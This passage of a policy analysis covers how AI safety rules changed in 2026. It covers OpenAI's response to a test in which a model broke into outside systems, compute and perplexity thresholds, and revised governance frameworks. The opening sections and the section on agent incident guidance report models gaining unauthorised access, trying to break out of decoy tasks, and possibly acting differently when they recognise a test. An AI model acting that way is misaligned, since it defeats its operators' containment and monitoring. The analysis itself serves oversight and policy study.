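Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but the original test ran without them. OpenAI had also concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include every test or training run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that nobody was monitoring this model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had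 underestimated it.

Such a gap was possible because OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a High model before deployment, but required them during development only once a model reached Critical. OpenAI had not rated the model in the incident Critical, since Astra was the first at that level and was not involved. A developer has to test a model to find out which level it has reached, so safeguards that depend on the level can come too late to make the test itself safe.

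Good testing makes this worse, because finding the upper limit of a model's hacking ability means giving it tools and letting it attempt things that the public product would refuse. These are the conditions in which the model is most dangerous. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had this trouble. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests.

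The ailabwatch post credited OpenAI's 2025 framework with giving prominent attention to misaligned models in internal use. The framework's weak point was the timing of its compulsory safeguards. This is a failure of guidance more than of reach, because the framework covered this kind of danger but did not require OpenAI to protect this particular test.

### OpenAI's changes after the incident

OpenAI announced its first set of changes on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It separated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended monitoring to all testing and reinforcement learning (training through rewards for successful behaviour) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It monitors any use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system raises a serious alarm and staff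 can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI was introducing safeguards earlier in development and using stronger ones when it scaled up the later stages of training.

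OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being watched. The Next Web gave this figure too much weight when it called it the only number anyone could hold the company to. The estimate varies a lot between tasks, and a company could use the full 20% on monitoring that doesn't work. The 30-minute rule is a better standard because an auditor could check it against the records of real alarms.

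OpenAI built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether Astra was less likely to cause a similar incident. A model could either work on its task or try to break into the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the tests as decoys would also not have tried to break in.

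In September OpenAI had another containment failure and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At the end of that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

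OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage. During research, the priority is containing the model. When OpenAI's own staff start using it, the company tests it for misalignment and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by the public. This approach fits the risks much better than a rule that mainly applies at release, because a model can now do damage at every stage.

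Anthropic's policy has also moved towards covering internal use, mostly by requiring disclosure. If Anthropic determines that a model already in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A rule that requires documentation before training continues would take effect sooner, provided that somebody can reject the documentation.

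OpenAI had apparently not published a new Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December 2026. In August it promised to extend the framework across training and deployment and to involve outside organisations. In late September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In October it revised a different document, its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI had proposed shared capability limits for the industry, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model exceeds one. OpenAI left open how the proposal would be enforced.

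The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework seems to remain in force, while many of the stricter rules that OpenAI follows appear only in its announcements. The company's practice is probably safer than the framework requires, but outsiders can't learn from the framework which of the new controls are permanent or what OpenAI must do before relaxing one.

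## Training compute and other general measures as triggers

A capability threshold can't take effect until someone has tested the model. OpenAI's tests in 2026 were sometimes too easy, and one caused a serious accident. Legislators wanted a trigger that applies earlier and is harder to dispute, so they chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are mostly floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule applies.

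### What training compute measures

For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, which gives the 6. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used per token.

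Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, the example would take about 19,000 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of training compute as a measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts because it has to plan the size of the model and dataset anyway. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a worse model, whereas a developer could deliberately score lower on a benchmark without making the model less capable. A high threshold also exempts small organisations. Using an optimistic assumption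 about rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶.

Training compute is a useful trigger only if it is related to risk. Researchers have found that more compute predictably lowers a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is imperfect. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a capable model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

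### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Requirements for "controlled models", under export rules | Withdrawal announced in May 2025 |
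| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines on the Act (July 2025) | 10²³ | An indication that a model counts as general-purpose | In use, not binding |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, heaviest for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
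| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, closely modelled on California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The model in the example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be well above the European threshold for systemic risk and well below the Californian one, because the two jurisdictions made different guesses about the level of training compute at which models become dangerous.

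Neither of the federal American thresholds lasted two years, but technology wasn't the reason. A new administration withdrew the rules that contained them.

The European threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria such as how many businesses use it. California's law doesn't allow designation on other grounds, so a model below 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model under that law.

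Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold. The Commission has apparently not yet used this power. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

It is unclear whether compute thresholds should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. But a regulator may learn that models just above the threshold are harmless, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips are another reason to raise it, because they bring smaller companies above a fixed threshold. A legislator who wants to keep the threshold up to date therefore has to decide whether to base it on the danger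 models pose or on the regulator's workload.

### How newer methods weaken the link

Better algorithms gradually make a compute threshold less effective. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's worked example of ordinary progress, then after about two years a developer can do with 10²⁵ FLOP what used to take 10²⁶. A model with the same abilities would then fall below California's threshold.

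Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, has a quicker effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce limits on computing power, warns that developers can use it to get comparable capabilities with much less compute and stay below a threshold. The review adds that fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, the first and largest stage. The EU Act partly addresses these methods. A recital (an explanatory passage in the law) counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune. It doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from that training.

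Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to recalculate the total every time someone adapted a model. Their recommendation was reasonable at the time, but the stages after pre-training now take a larger share of compute because developers of reasoning models use a lot of it for reinforcement learning. The EU recital and the Californian law both count these later stages, so they suit current training methods better than Heim and Koessler's recommendation does.

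Counting the compute used in every training stage doesn't fully fix the measure. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought more improvement than a larger pre-training run. A regulator ranking the two models by compute would have placed the less capable one higher. The reversal may have been temporary, since Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

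Computation at the time of use, also called inference, causes the most trouble because it isn't part of training at all. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × extra orders of inference

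A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is at a tenth of the European threshold. If a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute (four orders of magnitude), the sum is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Without further training, the model then performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table.

The formula understates how hard this is. Ord noted that many techniques for using extra inference reach a plateau, after which more computation hardly helps. He expected the plateaus to come at higher levels of compute over time, and pointed out that OpenAI had already demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini. Extra inference also helps some tasks much more than others. It works best where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, so it would probably help hacking more than most other dangerous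 fields.

A small model that thinks for a long time also differs from a large one in how many tasks it can handle. When each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord thinks this reduces a new model's immediate effect on the world. But it offers limited reassurance when setting a threshold, because an attack on a power grid needs only one task to succeed.

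A regulator could try to add inference to the total, but the threshold would then depend on what each user does with the model. Ord observes that compute thresholds were meant to identify dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of objects. He suggests covering models above 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as smaller ones, perhaps from 10²⁴, whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. This would catch most reasoning models, but somebody would have to decide how much a smaller model benefits, and compute was appealing in large part because it avoided that kind of judgement.

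### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that thresholds written into law were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

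Heim and Koessler agree with much of her description but think she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. In their view, a compute threshold should only be a first filter. Developers whose models cross it should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then decide which safeguards the model needs. A crude measure is acceptable if crossing the threshold adds little burden, and regulators already use some in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires a risk assessment from any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform with 44 million could be just as harmful.

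Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, since their developers only have to do some testing and paperwork. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never get the more precise tests that are supposed to correct the filter's mistakes. Heim and Koessler admit that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. But better algorithms, distillation and the use of more compute at inference all make such models more common.

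Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually rather than suddenly. OpenAI released o1-preview later the same year, and by 2025 Ord was describing inference as a challenge to the whole approach. However, Heim and Koessler had noted that pre-training might come to matter less, and had advised regulators to add other measures if it did.

So far the filter has probably missed few of the most dangerous models, because the companies that build them also do the largest training runs. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP still identifies companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even if it ranks their models badly. It is much less useful for finding a small company that has distilled a rival's model, or a criminal group that runs a freely available model with a lot of inference compute.

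### A fixed line or a moving one

A fixed threshold can also cover more models over time. Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models will exceed two fixed thresholds. They estimated how much compute the world would use for AI, assumed that developers would devote 30–40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as it was divided from 2017 to 2023.

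| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The EU may have to supervise fewer or more models than the forecast counts. Some models will never be on sale in Europe, and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the EU's rules could also apply to companies that modify somebody else's model, and the forecast leaves those companies out.

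Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which makes the check weaker evidence for the forecast. The forecast is also sensitive to whether developers move compute from training to inference, as Ord describes. If they do, fewer models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator who watches only that count could think the risk had fallen.

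The alternative is a threshold set relative to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could identify that model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. By their median forecast, this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The fixed European threshold would cover about 48 new models in 2028, based on the difference between their median forecasts for 2027 and 2028.

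A steady number is convenient for an agency with a fixed staff. But Kumar and Manning add that the choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance to the frontier. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon. Once a rival has trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the moving line rises to 10²⁷, and a new model with the old one's ability falls outside the rule even though it can still help the novice. Defences may have improved in the meantime, but the moving line doesn't depend on whether they have.

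A fixed threshold is better suited to a known danger, and a moving one to dangers nobody has identified yet, since these are most likely to appear first in the largest models. A regulator could use both, with a short list of duties above the fixed threshold and more demanding ones near the frontier. Both thresholds measure only training compute, so neither accounts for compute used at inference.

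### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different general measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and agree not to go beyond a certain score until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a wider proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

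To calculate the score, a developer gives the model text that wasn't in its training data and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise over n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. A later model that scored about 0.76, a probability of about 47%, started to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability reaches about 50%. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

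His main argument for the measure is that it has outlasted the tests used alongside it. The benchmarks for GPT-2 were useless by the time of GPT-4, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. He also thinks AI could soon make rapid discoveries about pre-training, perhaps as early as 2027. A perplexity score would show the resulting improvement whether people or models had done the research.

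In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. For the first limit, they want the proof of adequate safeguards to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not yet set a number for the first limit or a date.

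Amodei made a similar demand on the same day as Altman and Brockman. His essay, described in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, called for rules to stop developers from training or releasing models beyond certain levels of capability unless their safety and security improve to match. OpenAI and Anthropic both want progress to depend on proof of safety. Anthropic prefers to test for capabilities directly, but Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it has not named a concrete measure of its own.

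### Would perplexity outlast compute?

Limits based on perplexity hold up much better than limits based on compute when algorithms improve. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity score stays the same and a limit based on that score still applies. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee, speaking for himself, similarly argues that perplexity is a better basis than compute for limits on the pace of AI, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

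Perplexity is a poor measure of reasoning models. Pachocki concedes that long chains of reasoning greatly increase a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI introduced reasoning models and agents in between. The larger GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So perplexity seems to have the same flaw as compute, and ranks GPT-4.5 ahead of more capable later models.

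If the industry had agreed in 2023 to pause at a score clearly better than GPT-4's, the limit might have stopped GPT-4.5, a modest improvement, but allowed the whole shift to reasoning models. It would have become useful again only in 2026, when OpenAI's pre-training started to improve quickly. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

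This gap is a particular problem because OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on monitoring. The main way to monitor a reasoning model is to read its chain of thought, and how well that works depends partly on how the model is trained after pre-training. Perplexity doesn't measure that stage, so a model could become harder to monitor without getting any closer to the limit.

Other evaluations could fill some of the gap, as Altman and Brockman intend, but those evaluations go out of date. If perplexity is supposed to be a stable trigger while the other tests change, it has to work reasonably well when those tests fail, and between 2023 and 2025 it wouldn't have.

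Scores are also hard to compare between companies because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. If two models predict the whole passage equally well, with a total surprise of 200, their scores per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft has published a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but the company uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring surprise per byte of text instead, which would remove the difference caused by tokenizers.

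Agreeing on the test set would be harder, because a model's score depends on what it has to predict. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal codebase, which makes sense for tracking its own progress, but a model with unusual skill in biology might look unimpressive there. Developers normally want good scores, but a company close to a limit would benefit from a worse one, and could get it by training on less material that resembles the test. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders can't check the results when the codebase is private. A cloud company can at least confirm how much compute a customer has used.

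The limits are also hard to space. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If so, equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains between safety reviews.

If AI changed more radically and developers built powerful systems that don't predict text, they couldn't calculate a comparable perplexity score, so a limit based on perplexity wouldn't cover those systems. A compute threshold would still apply, since any system that learns on a computer performs operations that someone can count. But the old threshold would be a very poor guide to the new systems' capabilities, because all the evidence linking compute to capability comes from today's methods. Perplexity is probably the better measure while progress comes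 from pre-training, and compute is the better fallback if progress starts to come from somewhere else.

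## How property lists were updated: definitions and companion documents

Unlike a limit on training compute or perplexity, which covers only models on one side of a number, a property list covers every AI system, so its reach depends on how it defines AI. Most lists have kept largely the same properties since 2019. Updates have instead changed the definition of AI or added companion documents, which apply an existing list to a new kind of system.

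| Property list | First version | Changes to the text | Main companion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | January 2019 | Second edition, January 2020 | Frameworks for generative AI (May 2024) and agents (January 2026) |
| EU expert group's guidelines | April 2019 | None | Revised checklist (July 2020) |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | May 2019 | Definition of AI (November 2023), principles (May 2024) | Memorandum on the new definition (March 2024) |
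| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | None | Two assessment tools (2023) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Revision still in progress in August 2026 | Generative AI Profile (July 2024) |

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an American government agency that writes voluntary technical guidance.

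### The OECD's new definition of AI

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives. In November 2023 it changed nearly every phrase of that definition. It published a marked-up version and listed the aims of the changes in a report to its ministers (OECD, 2024).

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
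|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system can have objectives that nobody wrote down. A chatbot, for example, gets much of its behaviour from training text and human feedback. |
| "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" | Input matters, and it can come from people or machines. |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Generative AI produces content, such as text and images. |
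| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | The new word is clearer and matches other international texts. |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing after release, such as a recommender system that adapts to its user. |

Generative AI led to the addition of "content" and probably to much of the change to objectives. Recommender systems that adapt to their users were already common in 2019, so the last change fills a gap in the original definition.

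The old wording didn't clearly exclude chatbots, because a language model predicts the next word and "predictions" were on the list. But someone could have argued that a chatbot fell outside the definition because people had never defined its objectives. The new wording removes that argument. It also covers agents, which came into wide use about two years after the update, because the definition had included "decisions" and "autonomy" from the start.

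NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published ten months before the OECD's change, had already avoided most of the problem. It adapted the OECD's 2019 definition by leaving out "human-defined" and writing "outputs such as" before the list, which makes the list open-ended, so it covers content without naming it.

American federal law still uses the OECD's 2019 wording, including "human-defined objectives", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. The statute mostly coordinates federal research, so few people have a reason to dispute exactly what the definition covers, and it can stay outdated for a long time.

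### Defining AI in EU law and at UNESCO

Much more depends on the definition in the EU's AI Act, because a company whose product falls outside it has no duties under the Act. In the 2021 draft, the European Commission defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques in an annex. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- methods based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems
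- statistical approaches, including search and optimisation

Listing techniques was an odd way to achieve the technology-neutral definition the Commission said it wanted. The list was so broad that it could cover ordinary statistical software, yet a new technique might still fall outside it. The Commission planned to deal with new techniques by giving itself the power to update the annex.

The draft definition included "content" among the outputs two and a half years before the OECD added the word, so it could already cover a system like ChatGPT. But the classification of systems by purpose failed when ChatGPT came out.

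Legislators dropped the annex from the final Act of 2024 and adopted nearly the same wording as the OECD's new definition. The main test is now whether a system infers how to produce its outputs. A recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, but the line between inference and ordinary calculation isn't obvious. In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition, with examples of systems that fall outside it, such as basic data processing. The technical detail that legislators removed from the Act is now in guidelines the Commission can rewrite on its own.

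UNESCO's member states declined to fix a single definition of AI in their 2021 recommendation, because it would have to change as the technology developed. They described AI systems as ones that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, which typically includes reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This description fits reasoning models and agents quite well, although neither existed in its present form in 2021. It would be a poor basis for a legal duty, since people can disagree about what resembles intelligence. This vagueness is acceptable because the recommendation is voluntary and mainly addresses governments.

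### What the OECD changed in its principles

Before it revised the principles themselves, the OECD reviewed how governments had used them. It concluded that the recommendation "continues to be fit for purpose overall" but needed updates, especially for generative AI. As evidence of use, it counted 850 policy initiatives from the EU and the 46 countries that had adopted the principles. The count is good evidence that the principles had influence, but weak evidence that anyone's AI became more robust or transparent. The review was also the OECD's assessment of its own text.

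Ministers adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 3 May 2024. It kept all five principles for people who build or use AI and all five recommendations to governments. It also kept, almost word for word, the robustness principle's central requirement that a system should work properly in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions.

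Most of the new material concerns problems that generative and general-purpose AI had made more pressing. The people responsible for a system should now:

- address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression
- have safeguards for uses outside a system's intended purpose and for deliberate or accidental misuse
- be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways
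- consider intellectual property and labour rights when they manage risks

The review linked the idea of retiring a dangerous system to discussions at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 about loss of human control. This adds something new, because a system can be robust in the usual sense and still be hard to switch off.

Other changes had little to do with new technology. The OECD moved traceability and risk management from the robustness principle to the accountability principle because it had come to think they mattered for all the principles. It also specified that developers need to manage "harmful" bias.

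The transparency principle kept its name but became weaker in one respect. In 2019 the OECD asked for information that would let affected people understand a system's outcome and challenge it. In 2024 it still asked for plain information on the data and logic behind an output, but only where providing it is feasible and useful. That condition is probably realistic for large language models, whose developers can't fully explain how the models reach an answer. It also gives developers an excuse to explain less.

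According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, endorse the updated principles. The OECD does not seem to have revised them again.

### The European guidelines inside the AI Act

Legislators listed the seven requirements from the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines in a recital of the AI Act, with a short explanation of each, but nobody reissued the guidelines themselves. The recital describes the requirements as non-binding and encourages people to use them when they design AI or write voluntary codes of conduct.

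Some of the seven requirements also have counterparts in the binding part of the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the quality of their data, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These obligations don't include societal and environmental well-being, which the Act leaves largely to voluntary codes. So although the Act still names all seven requirements, a company can be fined for neglecting robustness but usually not for neglecting the environment.

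### NIST's profile for generative AI

NIST published its framework in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as being safe, explainable and fair, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST describes the framework as a "living document", but it issued a companion document rather than rewriting the framework for chatbots. This Generative AI Profile was published on 26 July 2024, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

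The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including false content, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement and help with weapons. NIST suggests about 200 actions, arranged under the same four functions.

Validity and reliability are a good example of what the profile adds. In the parent framework, NIST takes its definitions from international standards. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, and accuracy means closeness to the true value. These definitions work well for a model that reads X-rays, because it has one job and its output can be compared with a correct diagnosis. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, because it has no single intended use and there may be many acceptable summaries of, for example, a court case.

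In the profile, NIST introduces the term "confabulation" for false content that a model presents with confidence, including invented citations and plausible but wrong explanations. It recommends checking the sources and citations in a model's output before and after release, and warns against judging a model's general performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. A team could follow both pieces of advice before anyone defines the true value of a summary. The profile added a recognisable failure, and a way to look for it, to the property and testing step already in the parent framework.

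### Singapore's frameworks for generative AI and agents

Singapore's government agencies were unusually explicit about neutrality, describing their 2020 framework as independent of any particular algorithm, technology, industry or size of company. One of the framework's four main areas is how much people should be involved in decisions that use AI. A company can have a person approve each decision, have a person supervise and step in when needed, or let the system decide alone. The company chooses based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. For example, an online shop can let software recommend shoes without supervision, but a hospital would want a doctor to confirm a diagnosis.

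This method becomes awkward with an agent. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of actions, most of them harmless and a few very damaging. A person who has to approve every action will soon stop reading the requests. If they supervise from a distance instead, the agent may delete a database before they notice.

Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, deals with this by attaching oversight to particular actions. Under the framework, a company should set checkpoints where a person has to approve an action, such as a payment or anything irreversible. It should also limit the agent's tools and access to data before deploying it, and check whether the people who approve its actions are still paying attention. The 2020 framework already matched oversight to possible harm, but a company could have followed it faithfully without deciding which of an agent's actions needed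 approval.

These later frameworks depend less on the 2020 framework than NIST's profile does on its parent document. The 2024 framework for generative AI has nine areas of its own, including incident reporting and ways to trace where content came from. The 2026 framework for agents has four areas, which differ from the four in the 2020 framework. A company could use it without having read either of the others.

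### American guidance on agents

Singapore's framework came out nine months before the American document of October 2026, although the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the American document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The American document goes further than Singapore's on what to do when an agent gets out of control during training or testing.

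*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US intelligence agency NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An attacker tricking the agent into misbehaving isn't enough to make an event a control incident, because the agent was following instructions. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a control incident under this definition.

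Under the guidance, developers should give an agent only the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and prepare ways to stop it quickly. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

The agencies built these practices on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to handling security incidents, not on its list of trustworthy characteristics. The draft Cyber AI Profile, which also covers agents, extends the same framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that NIST deliberately avoided a narrow definition of AI in that draft. In November, NIST (2026) released another security draft, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems with a new index for attacks on agents.

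This choice of parent makes sense because an agent that breaks out of a test behaves much like an intruder, and security teams already have procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from intrusions. But those procedures also need updating. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its incident guide, possibly adding a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Participants at a NIST workshop had warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond.

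NIST is still writing some companions to the AI framework itself. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. But so far its most specific advice on agents has come from its cybersecurity work.

### Why the AI Act needed new chapters

A binding law has to specify which company must do what, whereas a voluntary list can leave readers to work out how a property applies to a chatbot. The AI Act set these obligations according to a system's intended purpose, meaning the use for which its provider offers it.

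The purpose of a system determines whether it is high-risk. If it is, the provider has to assess the risks of using it for that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The training data and level of accuracy also have to suit the purpose. For a tool that sorts job applications, the provider has to check that the data represent the people likely to apply.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this, because it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to sort job applications or write poetry. If the law covers only stated purposes, the developer may have almost no duties. If the law puts all the duties on the customer, a small recruitment firm becomes responsible for training data it has never seen. If the developer has to meet the requirements for every high-risk use, it has to prepare for hundreds of uses that may never happen.

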